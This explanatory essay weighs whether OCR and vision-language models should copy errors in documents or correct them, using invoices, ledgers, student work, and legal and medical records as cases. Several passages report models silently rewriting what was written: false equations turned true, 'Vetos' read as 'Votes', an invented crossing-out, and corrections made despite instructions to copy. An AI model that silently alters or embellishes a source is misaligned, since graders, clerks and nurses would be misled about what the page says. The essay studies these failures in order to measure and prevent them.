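# Should document-reading models copy errors or correct them?

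## What copying and correcting a document mean

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into characters that a computer can store, search and edit. Banks use it to read cheques, libraries to read old books, and accounts departments to read invoices. Reading machines of the 1950s compared each shape on the paper with stored letter patterns and output the code for the best match. Many newer systems use a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that accepts images as well as text and writes text piece by piece.

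Documents contain mistakes, such as a clerk's "recieved" or a column of figures that doesn't add up. Software that reads a document can copy a mistake or replace it with what the writer probably meant, and the person who gets the text often can't tell which happened. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of the field by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), defines OCR as faithful transcription, meaning that the output should contain all the text visible in the image and every element of it should be verifiable against that image. The survey allows a system to tidy the text if it follows a declared convention. A lot of software that people call OCR does not meet this definition.

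### From paper to use

Suppose a hardware supplier mails an invoice to a customer. The customer's office scans it, a program reads the scan, and the resulting text goes into an accounting system. The text can change at any of these steps, and it may already be wrong when the invoice is mailed, because the supplier's clerk mistyped a word or swapped two digits.

The scanner turns ink into pixels and usually compresses the picture to save space. Compression normally only reduces sharpness, but a fault in some Xerox scanners replaced digits with other, crisp digits. Many programs then straighten the page, convert grey to black and white, and remove specks. A decimal point is about the size of a speck. If the program removes it, 4.50 becomes 450, and no later step can recover the point from the image.

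Besides recognizing letters, the program has to find the blocks of text, put them in order and match each number to its row. Some systems divide the page into regions before reading any of it. Li and colleagues point out that if such a system misses a region at that stage, it may leave a gap that later assembly cannot fill.

Software can also change the text after recognition. A file can store the letter é as a single code or as a plain e followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, but a naive search treats them as different. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning the text of digitised books, converts such variants to a standard form. Its developers put accountability to the source material first, so they normalise conservatively and leave individual OCR mistakes alone. Other projects add a second model to correct errors in the first reading.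 *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026), a case study of Lakota, compares this approach with others.

Finally, a person searches the text, a payment program extracts the total, or a language model answers questions about it. Li and colleagues end OCR just before this step. They count recovering the cells of a table as transcription, but not computing a statistic from them. A program that adds up an invoice and reports its own sum is therefore no longer transcribing, even if it is called OCR. If a wrong amount then appears in the accounts, any of these steps could have caused it, and finding out which one requires the scan and sometimes the paper original.

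### Three kinds of reading system

Traditional OCR recognises characters from their shapes, with little or no model of what a sentence should contain. Open-source programs such as Tesseract and docTR find the words or lines on the page, run a recogniser over each, and return the characters with their positions. Early recognisers compared one letter at a time with stored images. Current ones use neural networks that take in a whole word or line, and some consult a dictionary, so they are not entirely independent of language. Traditional OCR typically confuses similar shapes, reading "rn" as "m" or the digit 1 as the letter l. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, found no apparent spelling correction in docTR's output. It also cautions that this does not prove higher fidelity, since recognition errors still altered the content.

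In a VLM, by contrast, an encoder turns the image into a series of numerical "visual tokens", a connecting layer maps those tokens into the form a language model works with, and the language model generates the transcript. Each new piece of text depends on the image, the text already written, and the language prior, which is the probability the model assigns to possible text before it takes account of the image. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page with the typo "prbolem", which a VLM will often transcribe as "problem".

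OCR-specialized VLMs, such as olmOCR 2, DeepSeek-OCR 2 and PaddleOCR-VL, are models trained or fine-tuned to transcribe documents. They usually output structured text such as Markdown or HTML to preserve headings and tables. Some transcribe the whole page at once, and others work region by region. They tend to be small, and their performance does not seem to come from size. Among the specialized systems that Li and colleagues compare on OmniDocBench, a common test of converting full pages, every one scoring above 95 out of 100 has at most 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger ones, with two to four billion, score 94 at most.

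General-purpose VLMs, such as GPT-6, Gemini and Qwen3.8, are trained on photographs, charts, code and conversations as well as documents. Developers generally do not disclose how much of the training material consisted of documents. Transcription is one of many tasks these models do on request. Users can ask for it in ordinary words, which is convenient but has a drawback for anyone who wants an exact copy. The same model will also translate, summarise or polish a page, and it can identify the intended task only from the wording of the request.

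The boundaries between these kinds are loose. Lee and colleagues classify the model MinerU2.5-Pro as an OCR-specialized VLM, Li and colleagues classify it as a hybrid workflow, and *ParseBench* (2026), a test of document parsers for AI agents, lists MinerU with pipeline software. Commercial services are even harder to classify because vendors often reveal too little about how they work. Asking whether a language model generates the characters is probably more useful to a buyer than relying on the labels.

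### Errors on the page and errors in the reading

Here is one line of an invented invoice, as printed:

> Recieved 12 brass hinges @ 4.50 ea., total 45.00

It contains two source errors, that is, mistakes that are really on the page. "Recieved" is a misspelling, and 12 hinges at 4.50 come to 54.00. A reading error is a difference between the page and the transcript that the reading system introduced. Any given word can meet one of four fates:

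| On the page | In the transcript | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| brass | brass | Correct text copied |
| brass | glass | Correct text altered |
| Recieved | Recieved | Error copied |
| Recieved | Received | Error corrected |

By this definition, "glass" and "Received" are both reading errors because neither matches the page, even though most people would be annoyed by "glass" and welcome "Received". *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same standard, under which a faithful model preserves what is visible even when the source is wrong.

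A model can also turn a source error into something neither printed nor intended. It could transcribe "Recieved" as "Relieved", for example, which is a real word one letter away. This complicates testing, because when a transcript lacks the printed misspelling, the model may have dropped the word or replaced it with a different one instead of correcting it. Wang and colleagues therefore report separate rates on one of their tests for anomalies that the model identifies and anomalies that it corrects.

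The total is harder to correct than the spelling. The clerk clearly meant "Received" by "Recieved", but 45.00 is wrong only in relation to the other numbers on the line, and changing any one of the three would make the line consistent. The total could be 54.00, the quantity could be 10, or the unit price could be 3.75. A model that writes 54.00 has picked one of these, and if the supplier charged 45.00, the transcript now gives a total that was never on the bill.

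### Four ways to write out the same line

| Kind of output | Result |
|---|---|
| Verbatim transcription | Recieved 12 brass hinges @ 4.50 ea., total 45.00 |
| Normalization | Received 12 brass hinges at 4.50 each, total 45.00 |
| Silent correction | Received 12 brass hinges @ 4.50 ea., total 54.00 |
| Marked correction | Recieved [Received] 12 brass hinges @ 4.50 ea., total 45.00 [54.00?] |

Verbatim transcription reproduces the characters on the page, including any errors. Normalization changes text towards standard spelling, grammar or format. The rule behind the normalized line above might be "use standard spelling, write out symbols and abbreviations, leave amounts alone". A reader who knows that rule cannot recover the original spelling, but knows that the 45.00 came from the page.

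Silent correction replaces a source error, or a supposed one, without marking the change. The normalized line and the silently corrected line both contain "Received", so a reader can't tell from the word alone which line they are reading. The two differ in whether anyone declared a rule. A marked correction keeps the printed reading and puts the suggested one beside it.

Archivists and editors developed conventions for copying and correcting documents long before language models existed. The US National Archives, in its *Transcription Tips*, asks volunteers to type words exactly as written, including misspellings and incorrect punctuation. Volunteers may add the correct spelling of a misspelled name in a tag or comment, so that a search for the person still finds the record. They may also type the old long s, which looks like an f, as an ordinary s, and they don't need to worry about line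 breaks or words hyphenated across lines. Even a strict copying rule like this one includes some normalization, which the Archives describes in its published tips.

Digital editions can also store both readings in the file. *Regularizing the Text*, a guide for editors, gives the example "We had some very nice whether last week" and marks the error with a pair of tags, one holding "whether" and the other "weather". A different pair marks spellings that were correct in their day but have since gone out of use. The distinction matters because a system trained mostly on modern text may well treat these old spellings as mistakes.

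### Counting the differences

The usual measures of transcription quality are character error rate (CER) and word error rate (WER). Both compare the transcript with a reference text that someone has prepared in advance:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions in the shortest series of edits that turns the reference into the transcript, and N is the number of characters in the reference. WER uses the same formula with words in place of characters. Chinese has no spaces between words, so Lee and colleagues count characters for Chinese text, which makes the two measures the same. Because insertions count as errors, a system that adds a lot of text that isn't in the reference can score above 100%.

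Suppose a page contains the sentence "We recieved 12 hinges.", which has four words and 22 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. A system that writes "We received 12 hinges." has substituted two characters and changed one word, so its character error rate (CER) is 2/22, or 9.1%, and its word error rate (WER) is 25%. Another system keeps the misspelling but misreads the quantity and writes "We recieved 72 hinges." It has substituted one character, so its CER is 1/22, or 4.5%, and its WER is also 25%. The transcript with the wrong quantity has the same WER as the one with the corrected spelling and half the CER, because both metrics count any difference from the page as an error, whether it corrects a mistake or introduces one.

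These scores also assume that the reference matches the page. If the person who typed the reference wrote "received" out of habit, the silent correction gets a perfect 0% and the exact copy gets 9.1%. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by altering the text themselves before turning it into a page image, and using the altered text as the reference. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) likewise changed characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic editions, then measured how far each system's output differed from the text shown.

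Preparing text for scoring can also hide a model's changes. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* standardises spacing and the encoding of accents before comparing texts. This is sensible, since otherwise two é's that look identical but are encoded differently would count as an error. But a scorer who also ignored capitals and punctuation would miss any that a model had corrected.

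### When nobody has said

Most requests for a transcript don't specify whether to copy or correct mistakes. Lee and colleagues gave general-purpose models the instruction "Extract all text from this document image. Output document text only." It doesn't mention errors, and a careful human typist given the same instruction might copy them or correct them. Models don't follow one policy consistently. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, one Qwen model corrected the misspelled Spanish word "avejas" to "abejas" (bees) but copied the misspelling "permamentes".

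It is hard to tell from a transcript alone whether the model copied the page or corrected it. *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model output that researchers first took for a recognition error. When they looked more closely at the image, they found that the misspelling was on the page and the model had replaced it with a plausible word. They had the image and a reason to check it, but an accounts clerk reading clean text on a screen usually has neither. Should a model copy or correct when nobody has told it which to do, and how would anyone know which it did?

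## Deciding whether a use needs the printed words or the intended words

A clerk checking an invoice against a delivery needs the figures the supplier printed, including a total that doesn't add up. But a colleague searching ten years of scanned mail for the word "received" would rather have it spelled correctly on every page, even where the original misspells it. A system that serves one may fail the other. When nobody has said what the text is for, copying is the safer choice, mainly because readers can see a copied mistake but usually can't tell that one has been corrected.

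### The case for copying

*Transcriptional implicature* (Sperberg-McQueen and Huitfeldt, 2026) sets out formal rules for what readers assume about the original when they read a transcript. Unless told otherwise, they assume that the transcript omits nothing and adds nothing, that its parts match the original's one to one, and that each matching pair is the same character or word. An editor can cancel any of these assumptions by announcing it. The editors of William Penn's papers announced that they would keep misspellings and slips of the pen, but would print the old letter thorn as "th" because modern readers mistake it for a "y". Readers who find an odd spelling in that edition can therefore attribute it to the writer.

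Readers assume that a transcript shows what was printed, and silent correction breaks that assumption without telling them. An accountant who reads "total 54.00" will believe that the supplier printed 54.00. Sperberg-McQueen and Huitfeldt describe what transcribers do, not which transcripts are good, so their account can't prove that copying is right. But it does suggest that anyone who departs from copying should tell the reader, which may take only a sentence.

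Mistakes can also be the most informative marks on a page. Two essays that share the same strange misspelling may share an author. A fraudulent invoice may differ from a real one by a single letter in the company's name. If the supplier and the customer disagree about the hinges, they will start from the printed 45.00, whatever the clerk meant. Courts and hospitals have their own rules about this. *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), an essay by an editor of letters to and from the US presidents Taylor and Fillmore, describes a policy of transcribing both words when a writer wrote one over another, because the pair helps readers see how the writer was thinking.

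In a classroom, finding mistakes may be the main reason for reading the page. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) tested VLMs on false equations assembled from real handwriting. One model transcribed 37 × 9 = 533 as 37 × 9 = 333, which is true but isn't what was written. On clean images, ten openly available models made such corrections in 1.0 to 10.4% of their readings of false equations. Using a second set of equations, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama estimate that if a fifth of a class's answers are wrong, between 2 and 16 of every 1,000 answers would change from wrong to right before reaching the grader. When that happens, the pupil gets credit for a wrong answer and the teacher doesn't find out that the pupil needs help.

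These changes are also hard to catch. In *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job*, a blog post about handwriting recognition, alix-tz gives the example "the hardest problem in digtial humaities has finolly beeen sol ved". About half the words contain a mistake, but most people can read the sentence and see where the mistakes are. In *Gemini as Transcriber?*, by contrast, Google's Gemini 3 Pro read "Vetos" as "Votes" in a letter about presidents rejecting bills. This drastically changes the meaning, but "Votes" fits a sentence about Congress and a spell-checker would accept it. *A Simple and Practical Approach to Improve Misspellings in OCR Text* (2021) had already noted that errors which form real words are difficult to spot. Errors in arithmetic are even harder to detect once a model has corrected them because, as Kawakatsu and Ishiyama point out, a repaired equation is true and so passes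 any consistency check.

A model's explanations can add to the false confidence. In a letter from 1799, Gemini marked the word "transmitted" as crossed out and added a note on why the writer had probably wanted to replace it. According to alix-tz, nobody had crossed the word out. *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive*, a test on Chinese newspapers from the 1940s, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 also invented whole passages that were historically plausible when they failed to follow an article's text.

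### The case for correcting

Most people who open a transcript aren't editing it for publication. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) argues that most historians and archive users would benefit from searchable archives. A plain search for "Thompson" misses a page on which a clerk wrote "Tompson", so someone tracing a family may never learn that the page exists. Search software can accept near matches, but it then returns more irrelevant results. Programs that fetch passages for a language model may also rank a page lower when its key word is misspelled.

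Exact copying can make a text unusable for some readers. FromThePage's *How Good HTR is Changing What & How We're Transcribing* (2026) describes an old agricultural catalogue whose printed layout Gemini reproduced as a table. Sighted people could follow the table, but it wouldn't work with a screen reader, the software that reads text aloud to blind users. The transcription platform FromThePage is considering separate accessible versions. This example concerns layout rather than spelling, but line-end hyphens, stray marks and broken words raise the same problem. *When Low CER is Not Enough* treats a model's corrections as a loss of fidelity, but allows that they may make a text easier to read.

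A rough text is enough for some research. The essay *Reading for Structure* describes a guest book from a plantation near Savannah, in which hundreds of visitors filled 159 pages with their names and home towns between 1933 and 1935. The historians wanted to know where the visitors came from and how their numbers changed. The essay argues that mostly correct data can answer such questions, especially when the alternative is no transcription at all. That is a fair argument, but "mostly correct" should be quantified. *Gemini as Transcriber?* cites an analysis of what appears to be the same register, in which a customised version of GPT-4o misread 27% of names and 36% of locations. With over a third of the towns wrong, a map of visitors' home towns depends heavily on people checking the table afterwards, as the historians did. Although the historians accepted rough data, they didn't want silent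 changes, and had told the model not to guess and to flag anything unclear.

The best argument for letting a model use its knowledge is that context can help it recover text that is hard to read. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two systems on 171 difficult calculus solutions by students. Mathpix, which aims for literal transcription, produced acceptable text for 55% of them. GPT-4.1-mini, which was given the problem's wording in its prompt, did so for 84%. "Acceptable" included transcripts with errors too small to affect grading, so the comparison measures usefulness more than exactness. But the 29-point gap is large, and a literal system can't preserve a student's errors if it can't read the handwriting.

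GPT-4.1-mini also corrected some of the students' mathematics. After an instruction not to, it still did so in some samples, though fewer than 2%. The rate may be higher among solutions that contain mistakes, since only those can be corrected. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama removed the context by cropping each symbol and having the models read it alone, repairs fell sharply, but exact transcription of true equations also fell, by 24 to 85 percentage points.

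Much of the disagreement depends on whether the mark on the page is doubtful. Human transcribers tend to read a smudge as a correctly spelled word, a habit that Sperberg-McQueen and Huitfeldt discuss as the "principle of charity". Cohen (2025), in *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition*, admires Gemini 3 Pro for doing something similar with a letter by the mathematician George Boole. It used the sense of the letter to work out difficult words, and gave both readings where a surname could be "Davis" or "Davin". Using context to read a smudge is part of reading, but models also overrule clear marks, such as replacing a clear 5 with a 3 because 3 would be correct. In the main *DiploMat* test, 218 of the 431 repairs changed digits that the same model had read correctly all three times when the operator and equals sign were missing from the image.

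### One loaf of sugar

The most impressive example of correction from context is a model's transcription of a page from a 1758 merchant's daybook from Albany, New York. In October 2025 the historian Mark Humphries gave a photograph of the page to an unreleased Google model, later identified as an early version of Gemini 3. The instructions were to transcribe the text exactly as it appeared, including spelling errors. *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?* (Humphries, 2025) gives one line of the page as "To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1". The model transcribed "145" as "14 lb 5 oz".

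Humphries first thought this was made up, then worked through the numbers. The line records a loaf of sugar at 1 shilling and 4 pence for each unit of something, and a total of 0 pounds, 19 shillings and 1 penny. A shilling was 12 pence, so the unit price is 16 pence and the total is 19 × 12 + 1 = 229 pence.

229 ÷ 16 = 14.3125 = 14 5/16

Merchants sold loaf sugar by weight, and a pound has 16 ounces, so the customer bought exactly 14 lb 5 oz. At 16 pence a pound, each ounce cost a penny, so 14 pounds came to 224 pence and 5 ounces to 5 pence. A purchase of 145 lb would have cost £9 13s 4d.

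The weight is almost certainly right, but it is less clear what the clerk wrote. Nobody reads "lb" or "oz" on the page, though a tiny mark above the 1 may stand for pounds. A commenter on the post thought the gap between the 4 and the 5 was slightly wider than the one between the 1 and the 4. In a follow-up, *The Sugar Loaf Test* (2025), Humphries prints the figures as "14 5" and calls the space somewhat ambiguous. If the gap is real, the model needed less arithmetic than the story suggests.

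Whether a correct inference belongs in a transcript depends on how the transcript will be used. A modern reader can't interpret "14 5", and a historian collecting sugar prices needs the weight, so the "lb" and "oz" that the model added help them both. But *What is Transcription?* quotes the textual scholars Vander Meulen and Tanselle, who define transcription as "the effort to report" what a manuscript's text consists of. Someone studying how colonial clerks recorded weights would wrongly take the model's line as an example of a clerk writing "lb" and "oz". The same transcript changed a price of "2/", meaning two shillings, to "2/0", which keeps the amount but loses the clerk's notation.

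A sum that works is also not enough reason to trust an inference. When Humphries tried GPT-5.1 on the page, it gave the sugar as 15¼ lb at 1s 3d. Both the weight and the price are wrong, yet they multiply to 228.75 pence, a quarter of a penny short of the total in the ledger. When both numbers are uncertain, many pairs will match a given total or nearly match it.

The inference belongs beside the transcript, where a reader can compare it with the clerk's figures, and nothing is lost by putting it there. The released Gemini 3 almost always wrote "14 5" when told to copy exactly, and it gave the right weight in 20 out of 20 attempts when told to add clarifications in square brackets. This is one entry in one ledger, so it is little evidence of how often such inferences are right in general, which matters a good deal in choosing a policy.

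### Putting a cost on each choice

Suppose a system has found something that looks wrong and has a correction to propose. Four quantities decide what it should do:

- p is the probability that the proposed correction is right.
- a is the cost of leaving a real error in the text.
- b is the cost of altering text that was correct.
- f is the cost of flagging, which means making a marked correction and having someone deal with it.

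Copying causes a loss only if there was a real error, so its expected loss is pa. Silent correction causes a loss when the proposed correction is wrong, so its expected loss is (1 − p)b. Flagging causes a loss of f either way. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest expected loss. The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

| Values | Copying, pa | Silent correction, (1 − p)b | Flagging, f |
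|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95, a = 2, b = 100, f = 0.5 | 1.9 | 5 | **0.5** |
| p = 0.95, a = 1, b = 1, f = 0.5 | 0.95 | **0.05** | 0.5 |

The proposed change is equally likely to be right in both rows. Flagging it is better in the first row because a wrong change there does fifty times as much damage as a leftover error. Flagging is worse in the second because the two mistakes are equally bad, and checking the change would take more of a person's attention than the small risk of a wrong change justifies.

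Silent correction beats copying when p is greater than b/(a + b). With the values in the first row, this threshold is 100/102, or about 0.98, so a system that can't flag should leave the text alone unless it is more than 98% sure. Flagging is the best of the three options when p is between 0.25 and 0.995, which covers most proposals. With the values in the second row, silent correction beats copying when p is greater than 0.5, and flagging never beats both alternatives.

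The value of p has to be measured on the documents in question. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (2025) found that only about 5% of the word-level corrections that a small Qwen model proposed from page images were right. That isn't a fair figure for current models, but it shows how far wrong a guess of 0.95 could be. With p = 0.05 and the losses in the first row, the expected loss is 0.1 for copying, 0.5 for flagging and 95 for silent correction.

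The quality of the text matters as well as the quality of the corrector. *An Unsupervised method for OCR Post-Correction and Spelling Normalisation for Finnish* (2020) ran correction models over the output of several OCR programs. Five of seven models improved a text that was 79% accurate. None improved the output of Tesseract, which was already 88% accurate, because they broke more words than they fixed. Those models were correcting reading errors, not source errors, but p behaves the same way in both cases, because a larger share of the changes proposed in a cleaner text fall on words that were already right. Showing the corrector the page image can help. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) notes that this method brought historical German city directories below 1% character error, and reports a more conditional benefit for handwritten Urdu.

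The value of f stays low only if flags are rare enough for people to read them. A clerk who sees two hundred a day will start dismissing them unread, and f must then include the errors the clerk misses. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) flags more selectively, using known patterns of reading error to pick out doubtful transcripts of handwritten homework on electrical circuits. In the paper's example, only 3.3% of assignments went to human graders.

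Sun and colleagues' work also shows why b is hard to determine. Many reading errors had no effect on a student's grade because they fell outside the marking criteria. They warn that the same errors could be catastrophic if someone used the transcript to build a machine-readable description of the circuit. The harm from a wrong change depends on what people do with the text, and one transcript may have several uses.

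### A novel, an invoice, a school essay and an archive

Someone reading a novel on a phone loses little from a typo or a bad correction, but would find square brackets in mid-sentence a nuisance. This roughly matches the table's second row, so silent correction is the best choice, and a note at the front of the book could make it declared normalization. But novels also contain deliberate mistakes. Huckleberry Finn complains that the widow wants to "sivilize" him, and a program that corrects the word spoils the joke. If only three in ten proposed changes to a passage of dialect are right, the expected loss is 0.3 from copying and 0.7 from correcting. Correcting the narration and leaving the speech alone might be a sensible policy for fiction, but it wouldn't protect the dialect in this book, because Huck is also the narrator.

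Each field of an invoice needs its own decision. A buyer can choose whatever is convenient for "Recieved", because the misspelling won't make anyone pay the wrong amount, but an error in the total could. If the three possible repairs to the hinge line are equally likely, the chance that 54.00 is the right one is one third. With a = 2, b = 100 and f = 0.5, the expected loss is about 0.67 for copying, 67 for silent correction and 0.5 for flagging, so flagging is slightly better than copying and far better than silent correction. The probability may well be higher than a third, since a clerk could easily have multiplied wrongly, but it would have to exceed 0.995 before silent correction had the lowest expected loss. Silent correction would also disable the accounts department's own safeguard, because the altered invoice would pass the arithmetic check.

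For a school essay that a teacher will assess, leaving a pupil's error in place does no harm, so a is zero. The expected cost of copying is therefore also zero, and neither alternative can have a lower one. The formula understates the expected cost of silent correction here because it gives a right correction a cost of zero. If 99 of 100 proposed spellings are right and b is 1, the expected cost is 0.01, even though the system has erased 99 pieces of evidence about what the pupil can spell. When errors are evidence, the formula for silent correction needs a further term, pc, where c is the cost of losing a real error.

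People who study learners' writing already work this way. Gold, Laarmann-Quante and Zesch (2023), in *Preserving the Authenticity of Handwritten Learner Language*, observe that existing transcripts typically normalize or ignore children's spelling errors and crossings-out, though software for analysing a child's language would need them. Språkbanken's *Transcription guidelines* for essays by language learners forbid correcting the author's mistakes or making personal assumptions, and recommend switching off the spell-checker. A corrected version would do no harm, however, to a pupil who has finished the assessment and wants to hear the essay read aloud.

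An archive serves all these users at once, and future users too, so it can't settle on one value for a or b. The editors of the Taylor and Fillmore letters expect readers to rely on their edition for a century or more. They treat a wrong word as a very serious error and in effect accept f on everything. At least two people go over each manuscript, at least four times in all. Few archives can afford that for millions of pages.

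But they can store a faithful transcript as the record and keep corrected or modern spellings in a separate layer for searching. A user who types "14 lb" would find the sugar entry and then see "14 5" on opening it. Because the searcher doesn't have to deal with a flag, f falls to little more than the cost of computing and storage. An archive that can keep only one text should keep the faithful one. Software can produce a clean version from it at any time, and better software will produce a better one, but recovering the original spellings from a clean text requires rereading every scanned page.

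## Copying errors in legal and medical records

One wrong digit in a legal or medical record can lose someone a fortune or kill them. Courts and hospitals settled who may correct such records long before software could read them. The person making a copy reproduces any mistake, and someone else with the authority to change the text corrects it where others can see. Neither profession always follows this rule, and a patient died in one Alabama case where it wasn't followed.

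### What a US court accepts as a copy

When two companies dispute the price in a signed contract, US federal courts generally require the original to prove what the contract says, but they usually accept a good copy. Rule 1001(e) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs (Rules 1001-1008)*, defines a "duplicate" as a counterpart made by a mechanical, photographic, electronic or similar process "that accurately reproduces the original". Rule 1003 admits a duplicate on the same terms as the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the duplicate would be unfair, as when a party copies only part of a document and the other side needs the rest.

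A photocopy of the hinge invoice is therefore a duplicate even though its total is wrong, but a neater version that says 54.00 isn't, whatever the supplier meant. In a note reprinted in Justia's *Rule 1003. Admissibility of Duplicates*, the committee that drafted the rules explained that when a court needs only the words, a copy serves as well as the original if the copying method ensures accuracy. The committee excluded copies later written or typed by hand, since a typist can make mistakes that a camera can't.

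A VLM's transcript is harder to classify because it comes from an electronic process, but the model produces the text word by word, as a typist does, and may write a different word from the one on the page. A party who wants to rely on a contract's exact wording would do better to offer the scan and use the transcript only to find the right passage.

### How a court corrects a mistake

Under the doctrine of scrivener's error, a court may read a legal text as if it didn't contain an obvious clerical slip, which a copyist can't do. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 allowed appeals against certain orders if a party applied "not less than 7 days" after the order. Read literally, this made parties wait a week and set no deadline. Congress had almost certainly meant "not more than", and in 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, read it that way. The Seventh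 Circuit in Chicago refused to in 2008, saying that judges should not change "less" to "more". Congress settled the question in 2009 by amending the Act to say "not more than 10 days".

The courts could disagree only because published copies of the statute kept the word "less". If a publisher had silently changed it to "more", the Seventh Circuit would have had nothing to object to, and Congress might not have learned of its mistake. If a model made the same change while transcribing a contract, it would be settling a question that two appeals courts answered differently, without its users knowing that the wording had changed.

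Courts also set a high standard of proof for these corrections. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a 1994 dissent that the meaning Congress intended must be "absolutely clear" before a judge may repair a statute in this way. A court can "reform" a written contract to match what both sides had agreed, but the party who asks usually needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" used in most civil cases. The hinge invoice has three possible repairs, so it would probably fail such a test unless someone produced the order or the price list, and a reading model normally has only the page.

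### Court reporters and quotations

Court reporters must record what people say at a hearing without correcting it. The U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, in its 2020 wording, tells them to transcribe grammatical errors, misstatements and badly constructed sentences as spoken. If a witness says "I seen him sign it on the 31st" about a contract signed on the 30th, the transcript must contain both the bad grammar and the wrong date. Even testimony that the judge orders struck from the record stays in the transcript, next to the judge's order.

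The rules do allow some normalization. Spelling and punctuation follow standard usage, since punctuation isn't spoken. Reporters normally leave out stutters and "ums", but they must include them whenever the omission could change the meaning. This condition is sensible but hard to apply. "Um, yes" usually means "yes", but if the question was "Did you read the contract before you signed it?", a jury might care about the "um".

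One rule in the U.S. Courts guide may encourage guessing. The guide calls it highly undesirable to mark any part of a recording "inaudible", because courts can't accept incomplete records, and permits the word only when transcription is impossible. A transcriber with a bad recording therefore has a reason to write down something plausible. However, a named person must certify each transcript as correct, and the title page must state how the court recorded the proceedings and how the transcript was produced, which is more information than most OCR systems supply about their output.

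Under federal procedure, a witness can sometimes correct an answer given in a deposition, which is sworn testimony given before trial. The witness reviews the transcript and signs a list of changes with a reason for each. The officer in charge attaches the list and leaves the transcript unedited, so lawyers can read both answers and the reason for the change.

Lawyers also use markers when they quote. They put *sic*, Latin for "thus", after an oddity to show that it was in the original, as in "We recieved [*sic*] 12 hinges." This keeps the mistake and shows that the lawyer noticed it, but the reader still has to work out the right word.

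The newer marker "(cleaned up)" instead shows that the writer has changed the quotation. Legal quotations fill up with brackets, dots and nested quotation marks as one court quotes another that quoted a third. In 2017 the lawyer Jack Metzler proposed that writers remove this clutter and put "(cleaned up)" after the citation. Writers who use the label also promise that the words themselves are faithful to the source. The US Supreme Court first used it in 2021. In the terms used for transcripts, it is a declared normalization, so readers know there are changes but can't see where. Critics worry that a lawyer could use the label while dropping a word that matters, which an opponent would discover only by looking up the original.

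### When the transcript and the contract disagree

Contract-review software often gives a VLM both an image of a page and a transcript of it made by a separate OCR program, so the model has the evidence to detect any disagreement between them. *The Legal OCR Trust Gap* (Mahfouz, 2026), an audit, tested how two small models use this evidence. In the main test, the models answered 217 items from commercial contracts, each with and without the OCR transcript. An answer counted as right if it contained the expected text.

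| Model | Right without the transcript | Of these, wrong with it | Wrong without the transcript | Of these, right with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 129 | 11 | 88 | 34 |
| InternVL3-8B | 66 | 5 | 151 | 71 |

Adding the transcript improved many more answers than it made worse, which explains why people build systems this way. The net gain was 10.6 percentage points for Qwen and 30.4 for InternVL3. But the transcript also made 11 of Qwen's answers worse, and a lawyer reading an answer about a single contract can't tell whether it is one of those.

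Mahfouz then altered three characters in numerical clauses of the transcripts and left the images alone. The gains barely changed, to 10.1 points for Qwen and 29.5 for InternVL3. Mahfouz concludes that the models treated the altered transcripts as authoritative. The scores show that the models kept using the transcripts despite the planted errors. They are weaker evidence that the models accepted the altered numbers, because an answer that repeated one would no longer match the contract and should have lowered the score. Presumably most of the answers didn't depend on the three characters. Measuring how often models repeat a wrong number would require asking them for that number.

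Transcripts were less helpful with other documents. On 180 items from scanned forms, adding a clean transcript reduced accuracy by 5.2 points. Adding scrambled text didn't reduce it, because the models ignored the text. On 180 excerpts from Korean criminal cases, adding a Korean transcript made Qwen write its summaries largely in English, and the share of Korean script in its output fell from 84% to 33%. Mahfouz traced this effect to four attention heads, small components that determine which parts of the input influence each new piece of text. Switching them off restored some of the Korean, but the same fix didn't work on InternVL3.

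Both models are small and well behind current ones, so these rates probably don't describe the contract software on sale today. But the problem has more to do with the design. The two models mostly didn't check the transcript against the page they were given, which a buyer may assume a model will do.

### Blanks, queries and a tenfold dose

Many doctors dictate their notes for someone else to type. A medical transcriptionist usually has more freedom than a court reporter and may tidy a doctor's grammar, because the note is meant to record the patient's condition and treatment rather than the doctor's exact words. The transcriptionist may not change drugs, doses or other clinical facts. If a word is unclear or makes no medical sense, transcriptionists customarily leave a blank and ask the doctor.

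Hydralazine lowers blood pressure. Hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety. They sound alike, and doctors prescribe both at 25 mg three times a day. A transcriptionist who isn't sure which one the doctor said might type:

> Start ______ 25 mg three times a day. [Query to author: hydralazine or hydroxyzine?]

If the patient came in with a rash, hydroxyzine is the better guess. But a wrong guess would look exactly like an order, and a nurse could give the patient the wrong drug. If the model leaves the drug name blank, the nurse has to ask the doctor, which takes the doctor a minute and may delay the treatment.

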